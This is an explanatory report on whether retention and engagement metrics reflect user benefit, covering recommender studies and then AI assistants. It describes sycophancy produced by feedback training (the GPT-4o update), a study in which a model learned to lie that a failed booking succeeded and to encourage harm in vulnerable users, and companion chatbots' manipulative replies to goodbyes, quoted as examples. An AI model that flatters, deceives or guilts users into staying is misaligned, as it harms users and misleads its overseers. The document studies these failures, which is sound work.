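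Engineers who build recommenders often treat retention as a sign that users are satisfied. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, write that retention "reflects user satisfaction." *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) lists retention and watch time among its "user satisfaction metrics." Some tests support this view. In a live test described in *SERM* (2026), a new model for judging how well search results match a query reduced negative feedback from users by 1.2% and raised 14-day retention by 0.036%.

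That test shows that a better service brings people back, but a system trained to bring people back may find easier ways to do it than improving the service. As the condition for staying showed, continued use also proves that a user benefits only if they can switch without loss or effort. Even then, people can keep returning to something they would rather use less, or wish didn't exist.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

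*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host. When a guest eats almost a whole bowl of potato chips, the host refills it, but the guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away.

In their model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share one user, and only the reflective self's judgment counts as benefit. The user looks at one item after another. An item is worth v̄ on average to the reflective self, which could spend the same time on something else worth W. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it, but the user can't leave while the impulsive self wants one more. That happens after each item with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness." On average,

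items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit per visit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the reflective self wanted. The second covers the items after those, each of which wastes time worth W. If the expected benefit of a visit is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app.

Suppose W = 1. The table starts with content that has no pull on the impulsive self and then changes it in three ways.

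| Content | v̄ | q | p | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.5 | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 1.5 | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Harder to put down | 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Padded | 1.2 | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |

Content that stays interesting and content that is hard to put down can both lengthen a visit from, say, five items to six. An A/B test of session length would show the same result for both, even though users benefit more from staying in the first case and less in the second. Padded content harms users even without any lapse of self-control. For example, someone may watch a series of ten instructional videos with interest to the end when one short video would have been enough.

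If the platform keeps making its content harder to put down, visits grow to 7.5 items, at p = 0.71. The benefit is then zero, and the user quits if p rises any further. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the content that produces the longest visits always leaves the user with no benefit, right at the exit threshold. This happens even though the platform in this model is trying to make people happy, not to extract anything, and uses session length to measure happiness.

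Engagement and benefit can also rise together, since content that is hard to put down is often more enjoyable. Suppose v̄ rises by 0.05 whenever p rises by 0.1. As p goes from 0 to 0.37, visits get longer and the benefit rises from 2.5 to 2.8. As p rises further, visits grow to about 9.5 items, while the benefit falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximizing engagement is nearly ideal for users if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

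The model gives a reason to prefer retention to clicks or session length. The reflective self can't always end a visit, but it decides whether to start one. With p = 0, the user in the example opens the app whenever the alternative is worth less than 1.5 per item. With p = 0.5, the user expects to get stuck and opens it only when the alternative is worth less than 1.25. At the higher p, visits are longer, but the user skips more days. Pandora's listeners likewise reacted to extra ads mostly by coming back less often. But the reflective self's choice to start a visit no longer protects the user if the impulsive self also opens the app, for example after a notification or out of habit.

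### Do people want the posts that keep them scrolling?

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each user, and the ten latest tweets from accounts that the user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

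Twitter users liked the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's tweets expressed much more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and made readers feel worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so the extra time was at best a weak sign that people preferred what they saw.

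The algorithm made readers feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make them happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test their algorithms for retention and people should return to what makes them feel good.

The researchers then picked the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see. This selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward that side stayed about the same. Choosing tweets by people's considered preferences may therefore serve them better than choosing by their clicks, without improving public debate. The selection also came from only about 20 tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked.

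### Habit and self-control

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured how much time people spend on their phones beyond what they would choose in advance. In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A random group could also set daily time limits, which took effect the next day and which they usually couldn't override on the spot. 78% of the group set limits that constrained their use, and kept doing so until the last weeks of the experiment. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, people would give up $4.20 to have the tool for three weeks. The tool could only restrict them, so it would have been worth nothing if they had already been using their phones as they wished.

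The researchers also paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These people used the apps 56 minutes less per day during that time, 19 minutes less over the next three weeks and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. Using the apps less had weakened the habit, which implies that using them more strengthens it. Participants predicted this accurately but hardly acted on it. After they heard about the payments but before the payments began, they cut their use by at most 12% of what the researchers' model implied for people who took the habit into account.

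Allcott and colleagues estimate from both results that people would spend 31% less time on these apps, or 48 fewer minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. A retention metric would not measure this, because a person who opens Instagram every day counts as retained whether they spend an hour there as planned or two hours they regret.

People can overuse an app and still be better off with it than without it. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, puts the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American social media users. It cites estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users. Overuse varied widely, with self-control problems accounting for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22% of participants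 and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

The participants were volunteers studied early in the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting their limits, so a plain settings menu would probably have had less effect. But short videos have since become much more common and may be harder to put down.

### When nobody wants to leave alone

In the ads study, Facebook users wanted $31 a month to leave while everyone else stayed. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 American college students for the same kind of figure, and also what it would be worth to them if everyone left together. As in the ads study, there was a chance the researchers would act on the answers. The table gives averages for current users over four weeks.

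| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they wanted to leave if the other participants had also been asked to | $39 | $37 |
| What they would pay for all participants at their university, including themselves, to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who put a negative value on the platform's existence | 60% | 46% |

On a scale where a campus without TikTok is zero, the average user is at −24 with TikTok on campus and would lose another 55 by leaving alone, falling to −79. Staying is better than leaving alone, but these users can still be worse off than if the app didn't exist, even with perfect self-control and nothing to lose by switching.

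In the formula for the exit threshold, v − u + s, other people's use lowers u, the value of the outside option. A student who quits TikTok doesn't get back the campus life that existed before it, because everyone else is still watching the videos and talking about them. The threshold therefore rises, even though the app is no better. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, by Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, similarly reports an experiment in which people valued other social apps much more if everyone had to leave TikTok than if they left by themselves.

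The researchers tested whether students simply disliked technology by asking the same questions about map apps, which people mostly use alone. Students valued those apps highly even when asked about everyone giving them up. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, also asked users who wished a platform did not exist why they stayed. The most common reason was fear of missing out, given by 40% for TikTok and 76% for Instagram.

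How many users are trapped in this way is less certain. When the researchers asked people directly whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users said yes, compared with 60% in the table. The figure for Instagram rose to 57%. The students knew that the mass departure would happen only if two thirds of their university took part. In the Instagram study, they put the chance of that at about 45%, though those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence less. College students live close together and share many friends, so the effect may be weaker for other adults.

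A company can profit from making it unpleasant not to use its product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's green message bubbles, which show iPhone users which of their friends don't have one. A system trained on return visits could learn a similar tactic if people come back sooner after a notification that their friends are talking without them.

### How a recommender learns to bring people back

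Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, published a detailed account of such a system in 2023. Its recommender has since changed, but the company still measures success in much the same way. *SWIM* (2026) reports a seven-day test on the app's main feed. The feed then had more than 400 million daily users, who spent over two hours a day on it. The test's two reported results were a 0.35% rise in time spent and a 0.05% rise in a seven-day retention measure.

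In Cai and colleagues' 2023 system, separate models predict eight ways a user might react to each video, such as watching to the end, commenting or following its creator. The retention system gives each kind of reaction a weight between 0 and 4, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted totals. Suppose one video scores 0.9 for watching and 0.1 for following, while another scores 0.5 and 0.6. With both weights at 1, the second video ranks higher, with a total of 1.1 to the first's 1.0. If the system doubles the weight on watching, the first ranks higher, with 1.9 to 1.6.

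The system learns which weights to use from how soon people return. It tries to minimize

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

where T₁ is the time between the end of this visit and the start of the next, T₂ is the gap after that, and so on. Kuaishou set γ at 0.95, so a gap ten visits later still counts about 60% as much.

Return times are a slow and noisy signal. People open the app at different times on weekends, and heavy users come back soon whatever they see. Cai and colleagues therefore compared each gap between visits with a predicted gap and trained separate policies for heavy and light users. They also rewarded the system immediately for watch time, likes, comments, follows and shares, so it still learned partly from engagement.

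Cai and colleagues compared the system with an older method of tuning the ranking weights. After 100 days, people opened the app 0.45% more often, and next-day retention was 0.053% higher. Much of the improvement came after day 80, so a short test would have understated it. They judged the system by app openings, daily users and retention, which can't show whether people came back because they were happier, more hooked or more afraid of missing something.

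### Changing what people want

A system with this reward can do well by satisfying people's tastes or by giving them new tastes that bring them back sooner. Suppose fans of cooking videos return after 20 hours on average, and fans of serial dramas with cliffhangers return after 8. If the app shows dramas to a cooking fan, that person stays away for 24 hours, but each such visit has a 10% chance of turning them into a drama fan.

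A system that optimizes only for the next visit will show cooking videos, because they bring the user back in 20 hours rather than 24. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the discounted total of hours between visits is 400 if the app always shows cooking videos and 270 if it shows dramas, so a system that minimizes this total will show dramas. A long planning horizon can give a company a reason to show fewer ads, but here it leads the system to show people videos they don't yet like.

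Someone who becomes a drama fan this way may be content, and people also acquire good tastes through exposure, as when a music service gradually interests a listener in jazz. One way to tell good changes in taste from bad ones is to ask whether people would have agreed to them beforehand. Retention data can't show this, because they record only what people do after their tastes have changed.

Cai and colleagues didn't test for such shifts, and a system that controls only eight weights may be too crude to cause large ones. Some evidence suggests that feeds can change their users. The phone experiment showed that use builds habits. Milli and colleagues note that people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, so over time even a chronological feed comes to reflect the algorithm's choices.

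But changes in attitudes appear to be small. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the 2024 US election. Its five rankings favored content such as constructive posts, reliable news and posts likely to appeal to both parties. An index of hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. The rankings affected only desktop use and were not trained to change people's tastes, so a system rewarded for changing them could have a larger effect.

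### What else could a recommender aim for?

Stray and colleagues' results also show that time spent on a platform is only loosely related to people's experience of it. With the new rankings, people spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 minutes a day more on X. Across the three platforms, they reported slightly worse experiences, and their well-being didn't measurably change. The rankings reflected what the researchers thought would be good for society, which may not be what users wanted for themselves.

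A recommender can instead learn from what users say. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes one that learned from answers to short questionnaires. In a live test, satisfaction, watch time and seven-day retention all improved. This supports the defense of retention, since it suggests a company can pursue satisfaction without losing users. But a company that judges every change by retention would still reject one that raised satisfaction and lowered retention. The live tests in *Uncertainty as Remedy*, which tries to correct bias in satisfaction data, measured only retention, viewing and interactions such as likes.

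The case against clicks as a measure of benefit is stronger, because people click on a video before they know whether it is any good. *MTRec* (2025) reports that average viewing time rose by about 7% when a click-trained video recommender also learned from an estimate of users' satisfaction. Longer viewing is a doubtful measure of benefit, but the increase suggests that clicks alone poorly predicted even how long people would watch.

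Retention is the most convincing evidence of benefit when people come back for something in particular. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month test at Pinterest, where people save pictures and links as "Pins," with about 12 million users in each group. The recommender learned to predict which Pins people would save and later return to. Clicks on previously saved Pins rose by about 1 to 1.4%, more than saving did, so the increase didn't come only from people saving more. Someone who returns to a saved recipe a week later probably wants to cook it, which is a clearer sign of benefit than reopening a video feed after ten minutes, perhaps only out of boredom.

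Another approach is to ask people what they want before showing them anything. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants described their ideal feed in an interview, and the researchers built one from their answers. People liked its posts more than those in a comparison feed. They also seemed to become more exacting after spelling out what they wanted. This could make the approach less attractive to a company, since exacting users may put up with less before they leave.

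## Can user feedback and A/B tests train an assistant to retain people rather than help them?

A recommender chooses among posts and videos that other people made, but an AI assistant writes its own answers. A company that rewards an assistant for pleasing or keeping users can therefore change what the assistant tells them, how readily it agrees with them and how it ends a conversation. The company can reward answers that users react well to during training. It can also test several versions of the assistant on users and release the one that scores best on user satisfaction or retention.

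Both methods can make an assistant more helpful, since people like good answers and come back for more. They can also make it more sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what they want to hear. An assistant that praises a weak business plan may seem more valuable to its user than one that points out the missing costs. The user's exit threshold then rises, even though the advice is worse.

### Choosing the version that tests best

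Suppose a company builds 20 versions of an assistant that differ at random in helpfulness and flattery. The two qualities vary independently and by the same amount, and a version's retention is simply their sum. If the company releases the version with the highest retention, that version will on average be about 1.3 standard deviations more helpful than a typical one. It will also be about 1.3 standard deviations more flattering. (Only one version in ten would normally be that far above average in either quality.)

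The highest of 20 normally distributed scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. Retention here is the sum of helpfulness and flattery, which vary independently and by the same amount, so its standard deviation is √2 times that of either one. The version with the highest retention therefore beats the mean by an average of 1.87 × √2, or 2.64, times the standard deviation of either part. Helpfulness and flattery each contribute half of that lead on average.

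A company that could measure helpfulness directly and choose versions by it would gain 1.87 standard deviations of helpfulness without adding flattery. Choosing by retention still brings 71% of that gain, so the released version is more helpful, and people at the company may not notice that it also flatters more. The table shows what happens when the versions differ in other ways, with all gains in standard deviations of helpfulness.

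| How the 20 versions differ | Company chooses by | Gain in helpfulness | Gain in flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally in both | Helpfulness | 1.9 | 0 |
| Equally in both | Retention | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Twice as much in flattery | Retention | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| Twice as much in flattery, and the flattering versions tend to be less helpful (correlation of −0.6) | Retention | −0.2 | 3.2 |

In the last row, the version that keeps the most users is less helpful than the average version.

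An assistant can be trained to retain people even if its company never tests many versions at once. Companies update their assistants frequently, and an update meant to fix one behavior often changes others. If a company keeps only the updates that raise retention, the assistant will accumulate changes that bring people back, whether or not the engineers intended them. Making a model more agreeable is also easier than making it more intelligent. An assistant could raise retention by ending a finished answer with a question, hiding its uncertainty so that users don't try a competitor, or encouraging people to grow attached to it.

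People who make this argument concede that the selection is weak, and as of late 2025 they doubted that it had shaped assistants much. Testing an update gives only a yes or no. In the example with equal variation, keeping an update only if it raises retention adds an average of 0.28 standard deviations to both helpfulness and flattery. Ten such updates would add 2.8 to each, but only if every update varied as much as the first and the tests measured retention perfectly. Real tests are noisy, and most updates are small.

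Training shapes an assistant much more strongly than A/B tests do, because it can involve more than a million scored answers. But a company can also use A/B tests to decide what to reward in training and how much, in which case a single yes-or-no test result determines what all those scored answers teach the model.

### Rewarding the replies that keep people talking

Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, openly rewarded engagement in 2023. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to predict how a user would react to a reply. Without changing the chatbot itself, the app had it draft four replies to each message and showed the user the one with the highest predicted score.

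The researchers tested three versions of the score on separate groups of new users and compared each group with users who had no score-based selection.

| What the score predicts | Change in conversation length | Change in retention after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +24% | +12% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +4% | +25% |
| Both | +17% | +30% |

Rewarding the chatbot for longer conversations did the least to bring people back. Rewarding it for replies that users didn't ask to replace, which is a mild form of complaint, hardly lengthened conversations but doubled the gain in retention. This is some evidence that people return to a service that satisfies them. But Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who talked longer and came back were enjoying themselves, and did not separately measure whether the conversations did anyone good.

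Chai also measured how users responded to delay. Adding one second to each reply shortened conversations by 3%, and adding two seconds shortened them by 6%. Drafting 16 replies instead of four would have lengthened conversations by about 14%, but at four times the computing cost. The company stayed with four as a compromise between quality, cost and delay. A company can use figures like these to calculate how much it can slow a service or cut spending on it before the lost use outweighs the savings.

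Chai's language model was tiny by today's standards, and its users had come for entertainment. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta later tried something similar with a general assistant. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. They do this for only about one reply in a thousand, mostly in emotional or personal conversations and often to end the conversation.

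The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Training took roughly 10,000 steps with 128 examples each.

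| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 replies | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts and goodbyes rose together because cheerful farewells tend to get hearts. With the heaviest weight on hearts, the assistant sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and it repeatedly said goodbye to someone typing gibberish. It also became bubblier. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

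A system trained to maximize retention would be unlikely to learn to end conversations early. Meta's assistant learned to get hearts, which are only loosely linked to people returning. Even if hearts caused people to come back, and the 8% figure counted hearts per reply, the increase in hearts from 100 to 128 would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02%. More likely, satisfied people both give hearts and return, and a model can get hearts without satisfying people.

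Han and colleagues preferred the lighter weight as the better balance, even though another version received more hearts. They left training on retention itself to future work, noting that such slow signals are much harder to predict from a single reply. Irvine and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. Measuring 30-day retention requires keeping a group of users on the same chatbot for a month.

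### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Training and testing both went wrong in an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one of OpenAI's two accounts of what happened, explains that the company trains its models on several rewards, for answers that are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its published rules and popular with users. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and recent information.

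Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Together, OpenAI believes, they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Changes that are harmless separately can together make an assistant favor flattery. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. Two changes each add approval to the total with a weight of 0.3. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores higher, 0.95 to 0.87, so a team that tested them separately would find no problem. With both, the weight is 0.6 and the flattering answer scores higher, 1.14 to 1.10.

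OpenAI's checks before the release generally looked good, and people in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, so it weighed these impressions against the good results and decided to release the model. It later called this the wrong decision. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

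*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many candidates for the update and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said users in the test preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's account lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but doesn't give the result for this update.

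A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team had found HH too prone to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI released HH anyway, on April 25.

Screening the candidates for intelligence first may have made the later test riskier. If the finalists were about equally capable, any remaining differences in daily use would have come largely from something else, such as their manner. This situation resembles the third row of the table of 20 versions, where flattery varies more than helpfulness.

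Users complained almost immediately. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Three days is too short for a rise in monthly cancellations to appear, so OpenAI was responding to complaints rather than to users leaving.

The rollback removed only part of the sycophancy. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, called GG, had also been sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because it was better at math, science and coding than its predecessor. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Users objected to the more extreme flattery and then got the milder kind, much as mildly manipulative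 sales pages provoke less anger than aggressive ones.

### Would longer-term feedback fix it?

OpenAI concluded in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." It planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

That could help a great deal, depending on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. Suppose someone asks for advice after a quarrel with a sister, and ChatGPT replies that the sister is entirely to blame. The user may give the reply a thumbs-up that evening and regret following the advice a month later. Asking the user again at that point could reveal the mistake. If OpenAI counts return visits instead, the bad advice might register as a success, particularly if the user comes back more often because they have one fewer person to talk to.

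In the Chai experiment, the effect on retention grew over the 30 days. A longer test would therefore have made the engagement-trained chatbot look better, whether people were coming back out of enjoyment or habit. Pandora's listeners gradually turned against extra ads, but users may not turn against praise in the same way.

### Do return visits show that ChatGPT is useful?

OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company looks at whether people return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to." This is reasonable for much of what people do with an assistant. Someone who brings ChatGPT a second spreadsheet probably found that it handled the first one well, and an assistant that nobody returned to would almost certainly be a bad one.

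HH is the best evidence against relying on this measure. If the four employees are right, people came back more often to a version that OpenAI itself withdrew within days. HH may also have been more useful in some ways, since the update improved its memory and gave it more recent information. The example of the 20 versions suggests we should expect both. The published accounts don't show how much of the increase came from each.

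Heavy use isn't always a good sign either. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may simply have used it more, so this doesn't prove that ChatGPT harmed them. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Some of them returned every day for hours, though these cases can't show how often ChatGPT caused the crisis.

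In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange." According to four employees with access to the company's Slack, Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

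A goal like this doesn't show what OpenAI then rewarded in training, since the company could have reached it with faster answers, new features or new customers. But the memo complicates the usual view that competition protects users. Competition discourages a company from adding burdens that people notice, such as ads and delays, but it can also discourage a company from making its assistant less flattering, because users who enjoy the flattery can switch to a competitor.

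### Different answers for vulnerable users

An average can also look fine while a small share of users do badly. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million users, that would be 1.2 million people, but they would barely affect an A/B test's average.

In simulations by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, a model learned to single out users who were vulnerable to manipulation (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, and had other language models play the users and give feedback on its answers. They then retrained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad feedback, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

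In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded encouragement. The model could pick up hints about each user from a description of their background. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, it learned to encourage those users while still giving everyone else sound advice.

In another setting, a chatbot tried to book travel, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave bad feedback when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

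Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same on these tests as the original model.

The experiment used simulated users, which limits what it can prove about real ones. Williams and colleagues decided in advance that some simulated users would reward harmful answers, so the results show that training can produce a model that finds such users if they exist, but not how many exist. The harmful behavior also appeared in other models, with up to 27 billion parameters, but all of them are now old and small. The training rewarded approval rather than retention, and it optimized only one or two turns ahead. Attempts to extend it to ten turns were too unstable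 to increase the harm.

In Meta's experiment with real users, the model added exclamation marks and needless goodbyes rather than encouraging people to take drugs. Meta also kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety throughout, which probably prevented a lot of harmful behavior. But an average over a million messages would hardly reveal behavior that affected only a few vulnerable people.

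### What the companies' rules say

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) pledged not to allow anyone to use its models for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy." It also gave companies that build on its models broad freedom to set their own rules, trusting that those that restricted their users too much would do worse "in an open market." That safeguard depends on people noticing a problem and being able to leave.

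OpenAI announced the current edition of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The edition is built around five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Making people dependent on a chatbot is hard to reconcile with that value.

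The new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec also criticizes any model that "optimizes for immediate approval" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). A model should consider how the user might feel after learning more or thinking longer, and may point out that they could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't decide privately what the user "really" wants. This comes close to favoring the user's considered judgment over their impulses, while leaving the decision to them. Mowshowitz reports that the pledge against manipulation is unchanged, and contrasts the Spec's rules with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. A rule can forbid a known trick, such as a pointless follow-up question, but a model with an honest character might also avoid tricks that nobody had thought to forbid, provided that training really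 gave it that character.

Written principles don't guarantee that a model will follow them. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec," a sentence that also appeared in the 2025 edition. OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help models learn the principles, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026).

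The Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released HH. But OpenAI trained the model to please users as well as to follow the Spec, among other goals, so its behavior depended on how much weight each goal received. OpenAI didn't give those weights in its account of the update. It promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to block a release over bad behavior even when the A/B tests look good, which will sometimes mean rejecting the version that brings the most people back.

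## What do chatbots do when a user tries to leave?

Unlike people closing a video app, chatbot users sometimes say goodbye, so the system can detect that they are about to leave while it can still reply. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched three sets of conversations for 60 common farewells, including abbreviations like "gtg" and "ttyl." They found farewells in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot. The share was about 12% both in 20,810 conversations with the wellness companion Flourish and in 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment on loneliness.

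More than half of the longest conversations included a farewell. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the most engaged users are especially likely to say goodbye. Their method may explain some of this pattern, because they searched whole conversations, and a longer conversation has more places where a farewell could appear.

### How six companion apps reply to a goodbye

Many companion apps, like Chai, earn money from subscriptions, ads or extra features, so they usually benefit when people stay longer. De Freitas and colleagues tested how these apps respond to a goodbye by having the language model GPT-4o play the user. After four exchanges with a chatbot, it sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers ran 200 of these conversations on each of six apps and checked whether the chatbot's reply to the farewell was emotionally manipulative.

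| App | Manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37.4% excludes Flourish, which the researchers included as a contrast because it focuses on mental health. With Flourish included, the share across all 1,200 goodbyes is about 31%. Neither average estimates what a typical user would encounter, because both weight every app equally, regardless of how many people use it.

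The manipulative replies used six tactics. (The shares add up to more than 100%, apparently because some replies combined two.)

| Tactic | Example or description | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
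| Curiosity hook, or fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% |
| Restraint | The chatbot describes grabbing the user by the arm | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if the user hadn't said it | 3% |

A language model wrote the user's side of each conversation and the researchers supplied the goodbye, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells." Someone who has talked to the same companion for a year might get a different reply. Still, the audit shows that these replies can appear within minutes of first talking to a chatbot.

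### Do these replies keep people talking?

In the main experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers built on GPT-4. Each person then chose one of three goodbyes. Jessie replied with either a friendly farewell or one of the first five tactics in the table below, and the person could end the conversation or continue for up to ten more minutes. The table's last column comes from a separate experiment on whether people would want to quit the app.

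| Jessie's reply | Messages sent afterward | Seconds spent | Words written | Intent to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 2.5 | 46 |
| Curiosity hook | 3.60 | 98 | 17.4 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 16.1 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 13.8 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 10.5 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 9.9 | 70 |

All five tactics made people stay longer, send more messages and write more words. The increases are very large as multiples because people who got a plain goodbye sent almost nothing. In absolute terms, the curiosity hook added between three and four messages and 82 seconds. That is very little for one person, but an app with a million goodbyes a day would gain about 23,000 hours of use daily.

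People stayed for different reasons. Those who got the curiosity hook mostly wanted to hear what Jessie had to say. Anger also led people to send more messages and write more words, but it didn't explain the extra time they spent. People who got the restraint message wrote about ten words per message, compared with about five after the curiosity hook. A typical reply to the restraint message was "Are you threatening me?", while a typical reply to the curiosity hook was "Sure what is it?"

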